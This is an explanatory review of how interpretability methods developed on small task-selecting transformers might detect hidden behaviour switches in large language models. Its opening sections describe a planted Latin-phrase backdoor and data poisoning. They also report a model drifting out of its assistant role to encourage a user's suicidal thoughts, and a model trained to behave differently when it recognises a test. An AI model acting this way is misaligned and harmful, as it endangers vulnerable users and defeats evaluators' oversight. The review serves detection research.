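# What small task-selection transformers teach about detecting context-triggered behaviour switches in large language models

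## What is a context-triggered behaviour switch, and why study it in a small transformer?

A context-triggered behaviour switch is a change in how a language model acts that depends on something the model detects or infers in its context, the text it is given. Gaperon-8B, an open French-English model with eight billion parameters, has a simple example. It normally continues English text in English, but it switches to French if the text is followed by a particular phrase of three Latin words. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, deliberately planted the phrase in 25,600 training samples, each used once. On new documents, the phrase triggered the switch 98.9 per cent of the time. Someone who did not know the phrase could use the model for years without seeing the switch.

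The trigger of such a behaviour is the input pattern or inferred situation that sets it off. Many of the switches that worry safety researchers have no fixed trigger phrase, and nobody has a list of them. Small transformers trained on mixtures of synthetic tasks face a similar problem on a far smaller scale, because they must work out from the context which task they face and respond accordingly. In some of these models, researchers have found the internal state that represents the inferred task. It is reasonable to hope that the same methods would expose triggers in large models.

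### Three kinds of switch

The Latin phrase is a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition, in which an adversary injects a hidden trigger during training so that the model behaves normally on clean inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. A switch to French is useful for research partly because it is harmless. Triggers for toxic language or unsafe code are harder to score and can degrade model behaviour unrelated to the trigger. Backdoors also need very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the number of samples an attacker needs barely changes with scale, so the poisoned share of the training text shrinks as the text grows.

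A persona shift can happen without an attacker. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines persona drift as a model's tendency to move gradually away from that personality during an interaction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, talk with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over the conversation, the model drifted out of its assistant character and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Coding questions and how-to requests kept the models they studied in the assistant role. The trigger here is a type of conversation, and the change builds up over many turns, so "switch" is a slightly loose term for it.

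Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, internal or stated, that someone is testing it rather than using it. This recognition produces a behaviour switch only when the model's behaviour depends on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one example, a model that Hua and colleagues trained in 2025 to act differently whenever it recognised a test. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, behave badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

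This third kind matters even though no one has shown that it is common, because safety benchmarks assume that behaviour under test reliably predicts behaviour in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this assumption silent. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model said so often that it was being evaluated that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Such statements may not go with different behaviour, however. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which they made little difference.

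### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The three Latin words split into nine tokens. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Between input and output, a transformer keeps a running vector at every token position, the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector at layer ℓ as a sum:

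h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the input token, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's two components. Because these terms are added together, a researcher can examine what a single component contributed. In Gaperon-8B the vector has 4,096 entries and the sum runs over 32 layers.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head gives each position a set of weights over the others and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. In models that generate text, no position receives information from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It transforms the information attention has gathered and often retrieves stored facts.

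### Tools for reading and changing the inside

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use that information.

Researchers often score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a linear probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. That is clearly better than chance, but far from reliable enough to use as an alarm.

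What such a probe has learned depends on the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for instance, contrasts GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. A classifier could tell these apart without any representation of testing.

Activation patching tests whether an internal state makes a difference to the output. The researcher runs the model once on a clean input and once on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with a single activation copied over from the clean run. Kulumba and colleagues measure the effect with the gap between French and English logits:

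recovery = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

Suppose the gap is 4 with the trigger, −2 with the trigger destroyed and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, so the copied activation restores half the effect. Kulumba and colleagues corrupt the input by replacing the trigger with random noise, but the model can still recover if the noise is too weak, and noise that is too strong can damage its other abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens per word as the real one, so the two runs use different phrases with nearly the same form.

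Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. Lu and colleagues add a vector at a middle layer, at every token position. Hua and colleagues used this kind of adjustment to make their test-sensitive model behave during a test as it did with real users.

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers can then inspect what each feature responds to. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may be illusory or have no causal role.

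Researchers need a model with a known switch to test whether any of these tools would catch a real one. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have an unwanted behaviour, so that they can test detection methods on it. The model of Hua and colleagues is one example. Gaperon-8B serves the same purpose, but its behaviour is harmless.

### One transformer, several algorithms

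The small-model research grew out of work on in-context learning, in which a model receives example input-output pairs in its prompt and predicts the output for a new input without any change to its weights. Earlier experiments had shown that a transformer could match a standard statistical method in context on one type of problem at a time. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single transformer could handle several types of problem and use the right method for each. They called this in-context algorithm selection.

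One of their experiments used linear regression with two noise levels. Each prompt held examples from a random linear rule in 20 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in some prompts and 0.5 in others. The best method at either level is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large weights. The best penalty is dσ²/N for d dimensions, noise σ and N examples. With 20 examples, it is 0.01 for the low-noise prompts and 0.25 for the high-noise ones, so no single penalty suits both. The prompts don't state the noise level, but a GPT-2-style transformer trained on the mixture came close to the lowest achievable error on both kinds and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. A second transformer, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, nearly matched least squares on the regression prompts and logistic regression on the classification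 prompts. Models trained on only one task did well on that task and worse on the other.

Bai and colleagues also proved that transformers can do this in at least two ways. In what they call pre-ICL testing (ICL is in-context learning), the network computes a summary statistic of the examples and uses it to choose a method. For example, it can choose between regression and classification by checking whether the labels are all 0 or 1, which one attention layer with six heads can do exactly. In post-ICL validation, the network sets some of the examples aside, runs every candidate method on the rest, and favours whichever predicts the held-out examples best. Three layers are enough to make this selection once the candidates' predictions are available.

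These proofs establish that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training finds them. The experiments measured only outputs. Bai and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of strong algorithm selection, but they also make the more cautious claim that a model good at both tasks has to be selecting "to some extent". Outputs alone can hardly support more than the cautious claim, because the best possible predictor does not always select. For mixed noise levels, it is a blend of ridge regressions whose weights depend on the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the general point that when a short prompt fits several families of task, the best predictor combines predictions for them, weighted by their probabilities. It adds that a model may select well among familiar families but remain weak on cases that fall between them.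 Finding out how a trained network arrives at its outputs requires examining its internals, which Bai and colleagues left for future work.

### What the toy researcher knows

Later studies used even simpler tasks so that there would be less to disentangle. In one experiment in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), every training sequence is a series of rolls of one die from a finite set of biased dice. The die is the latent task, the unobserved rule that generated the sequence. The task variable is the internal state that carries the model's inference about the die and affects its output. In these models, it is a mixture of directions called task vectors.

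Researchers can compute the ideal prediction in such a set-up. Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and the loaded die lands on six half the time. After two sixes in a row, Bayes' rule gives odds of nine to one that the die is loaded. The ideal probability of a third six is then 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/6, or about 0.47, which researchers can compare with the model's prediction.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, do much the same with Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They train a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of K chains over the same ten states, then compare its output with four exact formulas, each for a different strategy. They repeat this with different values of K.

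An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model hides a switch starts with far less.

| | Researcher with a toy model | Auditor of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the latent task labelled? | Yes. The researcher draws the task first and generates the sequence from it. | Only where someone planted the trigger or staged the situation. |
| How many tasks exist? | A finite number that the researcher sets, such as K chains. | Unknown. Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles to map personas, and nothing makes such a list complete. |
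| How often does each occur? | As often as the researcher decides. | Unknown, and possibly very rarely: 25,600 samples among trillions of tokens in Gaperon-8B. |
| Is the ideal prediction known? | Yes, from Bayes' rule. | No. No formula gives the right reply to a user in distress. |
| Can the model be retrained? | Yes, many times, with one setting changed each time. | Rarely. The auditor usually gets one finished model, sometimes without access to its internals. |
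| Can the surface form be held fixed? | Yes. Every chain uses the same ten states. | With a known trigger, yes, through matched fakes like those of Lasnier and colleagues. Tests and real use usually look different. |

Some of these gaps are easier to narrow than others. With model organisms, a researcher can retrain at will and has a label for the planted behaviour, but not for any other switch in the model. Matched controls help account for surface form once the researcher has a suspected trigger to match. The lack of a known ideal prediction is a harder problem, because a change in behaviour is not necessarily a fault. A good assistant should answer a distressed user differently from a programmer with a bug, and should write French when the context calls for it. A researcher with a toy model can compare its output with what the right inference would have produced. An auditor sees that a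 model behaves differently in different contexts and, without labels or a known ideal prediction, has to decide what caused the difference and whether it matters.

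## How do small transformers choose between tasks?

A transformer trained on a fixed set of Markov chains can predict the next state well in two ways. It can identify which chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities it learned for that chain in training, or it can ignore the training chains and count which states have followed which in the sequence so far. The two methods can give similar predictions, but only a network that identifies the chain stores a task identity for a researcher to find. Gibson and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and traced how each makes its predictions.

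### Four reference predictions

Each chain is a ten-by-ten table that gives the probability of moving from any state to any next state. Gibson and colleagues drew the K tables at random before training began, and every training sequence was 256 states long. The network had two layers, each with one attention block and one MLP, and its residual stream had only 64 dimensions.

Two choices define the four formulas that they compared with a network's output. A predictor can memorise, which means using the K training tables, or generalise, which means using only the sequence. It can also rely on one-point statistics (how often each state occurs) or two-point statistics (how often each state follows each other state). Suppose the network has seen 200 states and the current state is 3. State 7 makes up 25 of the 200, and it came next after 8 of the 20 earlier 3s. The four predictors then work out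 the probability of a 7 like this:

| | One-point statistics | Two-point statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise | Count the 7s: (25 + 1)/(200 + 10) ≈ 0.12 | Count the 7s that followed a 3: (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.30 |
| Memorise | Weight the K tables by how well they fit the state counts, then average their probabilities of moving from 3 to 7 | Weight the K tables by how well they fit the observed pairs, then average their probabilities of moving from 3 to 7 |

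The added 1 and 10 keep the estimates sensible when the counts are small. The memorising predictors get their weights from Bayes' rule, as with the fair and loaded dice.

Memorising helps because recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. With 128 chains, the two-point memorising predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, whereas two-point counting needs about 10,000 to match it. But memorising fails on any chain outside the training set, so Gibson and colleagues measured each network's distance from the four formulas on sequences from both the training chains and new ones. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

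Almost every network was close to one of the four strategies at almost every stage of training. With 32 chains, the network ended training with two-point memorising. With 1,024, it learned two-point counting. In a range between these numbers, it learned to count first and memorised later.

### Cutting one connection at a time

A close match with a formula suggests what a network computes but doesn't show how. To find out, Gibson and colleagues redrew the network as a graph in which each vector that an earlier block contributes to a later block's input is a connection. They also split attention into its queries and keys, which together set the attention weights, and its values, which are the information that attention moves. The full graph has 23 connections.

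They ran 512 sequences through the network and recorded the vector on every connection. Then they repeated the run, replacing each sequence's vector on one connection with the average across the batch. This removed any information on that connection that distinguished one sequence from another. They measured the connection's importance by the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They did this for each connection in turn and kept those that scored above 0.25 on a normalised scale.

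Testing connections one at a time can miss two that carry the same information, because cutting either one may change little even though cutting both would ruin the prediction. Gibson and colleagues partly addressed this with a follow-up test. They cut all the discarded connections at once, then tried adding and removing single connections around the remaining circuit. This led to a few corrections, such as restoring one connection to the counting circuit. In the networks trained on 32 and 1,024 chains, the corrected circuits alone kept much of the original performance.

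### Pooling the evidence, or copying from it

In the two-point circuits for both memorising and counting, the first attention layer looks back one step, so that each position holds the current state and the previous one. The circuits differ in what the second attention layer does with these pairs.

In a memorising network, the first MLP turns each pair into a vector. The second attention layer spreads its attention broadly over the sequence and averages these vectors, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to produce the prediction. In symbols:

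φ = average over the sequence of λ(previous state, current state)

prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

Here λ is the encoder, ψ is the decoder and φ is the task variable. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector, meaning the state the network forms on one sequence.

Averaging suits this task because the log-probability of a sequence under a given chain is a sum with one term for each neighbouring pair (plus one for the starting state), so the evidence for each chain can be added up in any order. But the encoder has to be nonlinear. The sequences ABABABAB… and AABBAABB… come from very different chains, yet in both, half the current states are A and half the previous states are A. If the encoder merely added a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one, both sequences would give the same average. The first MLP avoids this by giving each pair a vector that is not just the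 sum of separate vectors for its two states.

During training, the pooled vectors from different chains separated into clusters. Gibson and colleagues also estimated how much information the vectors contained about which chain they came from. This estimate rose towards the maximum of log₂K bits for K chains, which is five bits for 32 chains.

When the current state is 3, a counting network's second attention layer attends to every position that came just after an earlier 3 and averages the states there. That average estimates what follows a 3 in this sequence, and the second MLP converts it into a prediction. The circuit is a form of induction head, a mechanism also found in large language models. It doesn't use the training chains, so it works just as well on a chain that wasn't in the training set. It estimates only what follows the current state, rather than the whole chain. If the next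 state is 5, the layer repeats the process with the states that followed earlier 5s.

So two networks can both adapt to the context even though only one has identified a task. The second layer's attention distinguishes them, because it is broad in one network and narrow in the other.

A broad, pooling pattern doesn't prove that a network is choosing from a stored list. Gibson and colleagues simplified the memorising circuit so that it could not form an induction head. When they made the pooled vector large enough (about 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of states) and trained on enough different chains, this model predicted new chains well. Its pooled vector then supplied the sequence's transition statistics. The same encode, pool and decode structure can therefore carry either the identity of a known task or a description of an unfamiliar one.

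### Swapping the task variable

The most direct test of the pooled vector was a form of activation patching. Gibson and colleagues ran a memorising network trained on 128 chains on a sequence A and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the network on a sequence B from a different chain, replacing only that layer's output with the saved output from A.

Suppose A has reached state 5 and B has reached state 3. The observed output followed the chain inferred from A, but starting from B's state 3. It would have followed B's chain from state 3 if the pooled vector had no effect, or A's chain from state 5 if the vector carried a finished prediction. Exchanging the roles of A and B gave the same result.

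The swap shows that the network uses the chain's identity in the pooled vector. A probe could not have shown this, because it could have found the identity there even if the second MLP ignored it. The swap also shows that no other trace of B's identity was strong enough to override the inserted vector, although the rest of the network was still processing B. A formula written down beforehand described the altered output, whereas many interventions damage a network and make its predictions worse in no particular direction.

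The swap could not show whether the pooled vector holds the probabilities of the K chains or pair counts from which the second MLP works those probabilities out, because both would give the same result. Gibson and colleagues used probes to investigate this. They trained linear decoders to recover either the chain's identity or the pair statistics from the pooled vector, and compared them with decoders for vectors optimised to hold one or the other. Provided there were not too many chains for the size of the network, the decoders recovered identity better from the pooled vector than from vectors optimised to hold pair statistics. They never recovered pair statistics better from the pooled vector than from vectors optimised to hold identity. The pooled vector therefore probably represents how probable each chain is.

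The pooled vector's role is clearer than how the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains produce and use it. In these networks, the small traced circuit did poorly on its own, and restoring connections improved it only gradually, but the swap still worked. A version of the swap also worked in networks that memorise from one-point statistics, where the pooling happens in the first attention layer.

### Choosing by where to look

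In these memorising networks, the inferred chain reaches the output as a vector that a later MLP decodes. A network can also represent its choice as an attention pattern. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences that share one transition table but differ in their lag, the number of steps back to the state that determines the next one. At lag 1, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain. At lag 3, the next state depends only on the state three places before it. The lag is the latent task that the network has to infer.

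D'Angelo and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights with which a three-layer transformer, made of attention alone, solves the problem:

1. At each position, the first layer scores every candidate lag. The score is the probability, under the shared table, of moving to the present state from the state that many places back, divided by the total for all the lags. If the probabilities for lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the scores are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375.
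2. The second layer gathers the scores from the whole sequence at the latest position. It uses several heads, which keeps the scores for different lags from mixing.
3. The third layer attends to the states from which the next one might follow, one for each lag, and copies from them. The weight on each lag is proportional to exp(β × its average score).

The number β sets how sharply the third layer favours the lag with the highest score. The trained networks learned large values of β, so nearly all the attention went to that lag. An ideal Bayesian predictor would instead average over the lags according to their probabilities, and would settle on one only as the evidence accumulated. D'Angelo and colleagues call this circuit in the trained networks a selective induction head. It uses accumulated evidence to select which position to copy from, whereas the induction head in a counting network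 always looks for earlier matches to the current state.

The trained networks performed as well as the hand-built one and had similar attention patterns, and attention-only networks with two layers could not solve the task. This is good evidence that training finds something close to the hand-built construction, but it relies on similarities between them, and swapping the accumulated scores would test this more directly. The theory is also incomplete, because the method requires the correct lag to have the highest expected score, which D'Angelo and colleagues proved only for simpler cases and checked by simulation for the rest.

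Whether a researcher finds a task variable here could depend on where they look. After the second layer, the residual stream contains the accumulated scores, and a probe might well read the lag from them. But the choice is a set of attention weights, and the hand-built network computes its output from the copied state alone. That state doesn't encode the lag, because a 7 copied from one place back is identical to a 7 copied from three places back.

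*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends the problem to sequences with no single correct lag. Each sequence mixes lags in its own proportions, say lag 1 for 70 per cent of the steps and lag 2 for the other 30, and the network has to estimate those proportions. D'Angelo and Flammarion's hand-built solution again has three layers, and its final attention weights have the same mathematical form as before, but they now represent the estimated proportions, whereas in the earlier trained networks they selected a single lag. They proved that the estimate equals one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to quantities that must sum to one, and that it approximates the ideal Bayesian prediction. Three-layer networks trained from scratch closely matched the hand-built solution in their predictions and attention patterns.

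### When does a single task variable form?

Earlier experiments with regression tasks found vectors that encode the inferred task, as well as cases where no such vectors appear. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear rules in 16 dimensions. The 16 weights were divided into four groups of four, and in each rule only one group could have nonzero weights. If the active group is known, four examples are enough to determine a noise-free rule. Otherwise, it may take as many as 16.

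The network learned one of the four groups before the other three. Partway through training, its layer 5 activations formed one cluster for that group and another for the remaining three. Its error on the first group had by then fallen to the level expected of a four-dimensional problem. By the end of training, all four groups had separated, and the network solved all of them efficiently.

Han and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 activations for one group with the average activations for another. At the intermediate stage, replacements within the cluster of three had little effect, while replacements across clusters sharply raised the error. At the end of training, activations from any wrong group raised the error. The replacements thus raised the error mainly when the network had learned to tell the two groups apart. This is weaker evidence than the Markov chain swap provided, because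 a rise in error shows that the activations matter but not that the output follows the inserted task's rule.

In another experiment, the same group mixed whole families of regression: linear, sparse linear, quadratic and a variant of linear regression with a bent output. The network did well on all but the quadratic problems, yet its internal representations of the different families overlapped heavily. Han and colleagues suspected that a single algorithm was solving the other three families. When they removed attention heads one at a time, the same heads mattered for all three, whereas the four groups in the earlier experiment had each relied on different heads. Overlap doesn't prove that the network held no information about the family, but a single algorithm would fit both findings, and solving the problems seems to have required little distinction between the three families.

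Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used a stricter test, in which one activation has to replace all the examples. They trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that alternated inputs and outputs of a random linear rule in six dimensions. They then saved the activation at an output position and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a placeholder and a new input. Random guessing gives a mean squared error of about 1.2. With the inserted activation, the error was about 0.25, which is somewhat higher than the network's error when given the examples themselves.

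Even this modest success depended on the input format. Studies of large language models had placed a "maps-to" token, such as an arrow, between each input and its output, and found task information at that token. When Yang and colleagues trained small models with such a token, they found no evidence of task encoding. They suggest that a pretrained language model has already learned to treat the arrow as meaningful and collects task information there, while a model trained from scratch on fixed positions doesn't need a separator. Even if this explanation is wrong, the result suggests that a detail of the input layout can determine whether a task variable appears where researchers expect it.

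The search was also harder in deeper models. With four or more layers, the task information tended to spread across several of them. With eight, inserting a single activation worked little better than guessing, even when the model only had to choose among nine arithmetic rules.

Yang and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the eight-layer network for answering a query without examples, using an inserted activation from a layer they had chosen. When that layer was in the middle of the network or later, the activation worked almost as well as a full set of examples. The networks trained with and without this term handled ordinary prompts about equally well, but only the one trained with it had a task variable that fitted into a single activation. A network can therefore select tasks correctly without having one localised task variable, and failing to find one is weak evidence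 that the network treats its tasks alike.

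## How is the task variable measured and moved?

A network may have no localised task variable, so a researcher looking for one needs tests that the network could fail. Yan and colleagues test for four properties of the residual stream. They examine only the vectors that pass between layers, not which attention heads produced them. This gives less detail than the circuits of Gibson and colleagues, but the method is easier to apply to other networks.

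### Dice, chains and linear rules

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence. In the dice experiment, each sequence is 128 rolls of one six-sided die, whose face probabilities the researchers drew at random before training. In the Markov experiment, it is 192 steps of a random chain over six states. In the regression experiment, it is 64 pairs, each an input with six entries followed by the noisy output of a linear rule. The dice and Markov networks have six layers and the regression network has 16, and all have a residual stream with 128 entries. For the main measurements, each network had trained on only three tasks (three dice, three chains or three rules).

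In all three experiments, once the task is fixed, the next token depends at most on the current one. The rest of the sequence matters only as evidence about the task. A well-trained network therefore needs only the task and the current token from its context, and its internal state should reflect little else.

### A task vector as a centred average

To estimate the task vector for one die, Yan and colleagues run many sequences from that die through the network, average the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtract the average over all the dice. In symbols, the vector for task k is

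θ(k) = limit, as t grows, of [average of h(t) over sequences from task k − μ(t)]

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t, and μ(t) is its average over all the tasks. Averaging over sequences of the same task cancels what varies between them. Subtracting μ(t) removes what the tasks share and makes the task vectors sum to zero. With two tasks, one vector is the negative of the other. With three, the vectors are the corners of a triangle centred on the overall average.

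The definition needs a limit because a few tokens rarely identify the task. In practice, Yan and colleagues averaged over a window of about 15 to 30 positions late in the sequence, where the evidence usually favours one task heavily.

These are fixed reference points, one for each task, and the task variable on a given sequence is a blend of them. The task vectors of Gibson and colleagues, by contrast, differ from sequence to sequence.

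### Four properties

Each property is a stronger claim than the one before about what the state contains. In the formulas, k is the true task and a is the current token.

- P0, stability: the average of ‖h(t) − m(t, k, a)‖² goes to 0 as t grows, where m(t, k, a) is the average state for that task and token. Given enough context, two sequences from the same die that both end in a four should produce almost the same vector.
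- P1, additivity: h(t) approaches μ(t) + θ(k) + ν(a). The task and the token each contribute their own vector, and the token's vector ν(a) is the same whatever the task.
- P2, interpolation: h(t) ≈ μ(t) + Σ β(t, j) θ(j) + ν(a), where the weights β are never negative and sum to one. While the task is still uncertain, the state contains a weighted average of the task vectors.
- P3, posterior agreement: β(t, j) ≈ the probability of task j given the first t tokens. The weights are the ones that Bayes' rule prescribes.

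Posterior agreement (P3) includes interpolation by definition. Once only one task fits the evidence, its weight goes to one and the others go to zero, which leaves the additive formula. Additivity implies stability. Evidence for P3 is therefore also evidence for interpolation, additivity and stability.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a separate reason to expect something like additivity. It shows that when a belief splits into independent factors, a network can store each factor in its own subspace without losing information. Beliefs about one factor with three values and another with six then need (3 − 1) + (6 − 1) = 7 dimensions, whereas a joint representation spans 3 × 6 = 18. The paper predicts that networks will put the factors in orthogonal subspaces. This is stricter than additivity, which allows task and token vectors to point in overlapping directions.

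### Two dice worked through

The loaded die from the earlier example, A, shows six with probability 1/2 and each other face with probability 1/10. The fair die, B, shows each face with probability 1/6. A six therefore multiplies the odds on A by 3, and any other face multiplies them by 0.6. If the two dice were equally common in training, the odds start at 1, and after six, six, four they are 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4. The probability of A is then 5.4/6.4, or about 0.84.

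With only two tasks, θ(B) = −θ(A), so the task part of the state should be

0.84 θ(A) + 0.16 θ(B) ≈ 0.69 θ(A)

The state has moved about 69 per cent of the way from the midpoint to A's corner. The ideal probability of another six, calculated as before, is about 0.45.

Yan and colleagues prove that a network can turn such a state into such a prediction with two more transformer blocks, provided that the task and token vectors are linearly independent and every outcome has some minimum probability. Their construction uses an MLP with one hidden unit for each combination of task and token. The unit for "die A, token four" takes A's weight, adds 1 if the current token is a four, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive. After six, six, four it outputs 0.84 + 1 − 1 = 0.84, while the unit for "die A, token six" outputs 0 because 0.84 + 0 − 1 is negative. Only the units for the current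 token are active, each in proportion to the probability of its task, and each adds its task's prediction. A second MLP converts the total into logits. Like the proofs of Bai and colleagues, this one shows only that suitable network weights exist.

If A was rare in training, with one sequence in a thousand, the same three rolls raise the odds from 1/999 to 5.4/999, so the probability of A is only about 0.5 per cent. The state stays near B's corner, and the network predicts as if the die were fair. If the sequence had started with a run of sixes instead, the probability of A would be about 7 per cent after four of them, 42 per cent after six and 95 per cent after nine. Each six multiplies the odds by the same factor, but most of the change in probability happens within about five rolls. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) finds the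 same S-shaped curve in language models, except that each further example adds somewhat less evidence than the one before.

Suppose the sequences can also contain a special symbol that is a million times more likely under A than under B. If it appears after six, six, four, the odds on A rise to about 5,400 to 1, and the probability of A jumps from about 0.5 to 99.98 per cent. The updating rule is the same as for the sixes, but the evidence is much stronger. A persona that shifts over many turns and a backdoor that responds to one phrase could in principle both work like this, so we can infer little about a switch's mechanism from how abrupt it is.

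### What the states contain

To test stability, Yan and colleagues grouped the states at the last position by task and current token, then calculated the fraction of total variance that remained within the groups. This fraction would be zero if task and token fully determined the state.

They tested additivity by measuring how much of the variance between groups a sum of task and token effects could not explain, a remainder called the interaction. Suppose one entry of the state averages 3 for chain 1 in state 5, and 1 for the other three combinations of chain 1 or 2 with state 2 or 5. Chain 1 and state 5 each raise the entry by 1 on average, but the sum of these effects does not capture the extra response when they occur together. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance between groups in this example.

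The results for the six layers, which Yan and colleagues number from 0, were:

| Share of variance | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice: unexplained by task and token | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Markov: unexplained by task and token | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Dice: interaction | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
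| Markov: interaction | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

Stability holds well in every layer. The unexplained share is slightly higher in the regression network, at 4 to 8 per cent in the layers Yan and colleagues list. Additivity holds throughout the dice network but fails in the last two layers of the Markov network, where interaction accounts for about half the variance between groups.

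The difference between the two networks makes sense because only the chain network has to combine the task with the current token. What follows state 5 differs from one chain to the next, whereas the right prediction for a die is the same whatever the current token is. The regression network's output also depends on both the rule and the current input, and its interaction rises from below 0.001 to 0.117 in the later layers.

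Yan and colleagues found further evidence that the interaction comes from preparing the output. They predicted the Markov network's states from the task, the current token and the network's own output logits. The logits accounted for about 5 per cent of what the task and token left unexplained in the first layers, 36 per cent in layer 2 and 86 per cent in layer 5. Including the logits removed nearly all the interaction in the late layers. Some of the rise is inevitable, because the network computes its logits from the last layer's state. But the task label's contribution also fell, from about 70 per cent of what the token and logits left unexplained in layers 2 and 3 to 42 per cent in layer 5. The last layers still contain information about the task, but they have largely merged it into the prediction.

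To measure interpolation, Yan and colleagues found the blend of task vectors closest to each state. The formula explained most of the variance at most positions and layers, although the share fell to 60 and 52 per cent in the last two Markov layers. This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because in layer 3 of the Markov network, random vectors of the same length explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 90 per cent for the correct task vectors. The random vectors probably did this well because the formula also contains the token vectors, which fit well whatever the task vectors are.

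Agreement with the true posterior is much harder to get by chance. In the same layer, the weights on the correct task vectors explained 98 per cent of the variation in the true posterior, compared with 16 per cent for the random vectors. The match held when Yan and colleagues allowed negative weights, so the constraint on the weights didn't create it.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found a Bayesian belief inside a small transformer. It used a single process with hidden states, calculated the ideal belief about those states at each position, and fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to these beliefs. The map recovered an intricate fractal pattern that is unlikely to appear by chance, but the fit used the ideal beliefs as its target. Yan and colleagues instead built their task vectors from late positions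 without using the posterior, then compared the weights at earlier positions with the posterior.

Other work with exact posteriors supports the general picture. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) summarises controlled tests in which small transformers tracked the hidden states of a process to within a KL divergence of 0.05 bits from the ideal. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which used networks with two to three million parameters, concludes that such tests show transformers can do Bayesian updating when the problem is well specified, but leave open how this relates to reasoning in natural language.

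### Setting the belief by hand

The agreement between weights and posterior is still a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them. At each position they drew a random set of target weights α*, removed the part of the state that lay in the plane of the task vectors, and inserted the target blend:

new h(t) = μ(t) + Σ α*(j) θ(j) + the part of h(t) − μ(t) outside the task plane

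They then let the network finish its computation and compared its output with the prediction of a Bayesian predictor with those weights. Suppose the target is 50 per cent chain 1, 30 per cent chain 2 and 20 per cent chain 3, and the current state is 5. The output should then be the average of the three chains' probabilities for the state after 5, weighted in those proportions.

Here the researchers chose the belief freely, including blends that the network might rarely form on its own. The swap by Gibson and colleagues was more limited because it could move the inferred chain only to a state that the network had reached on another sequence.

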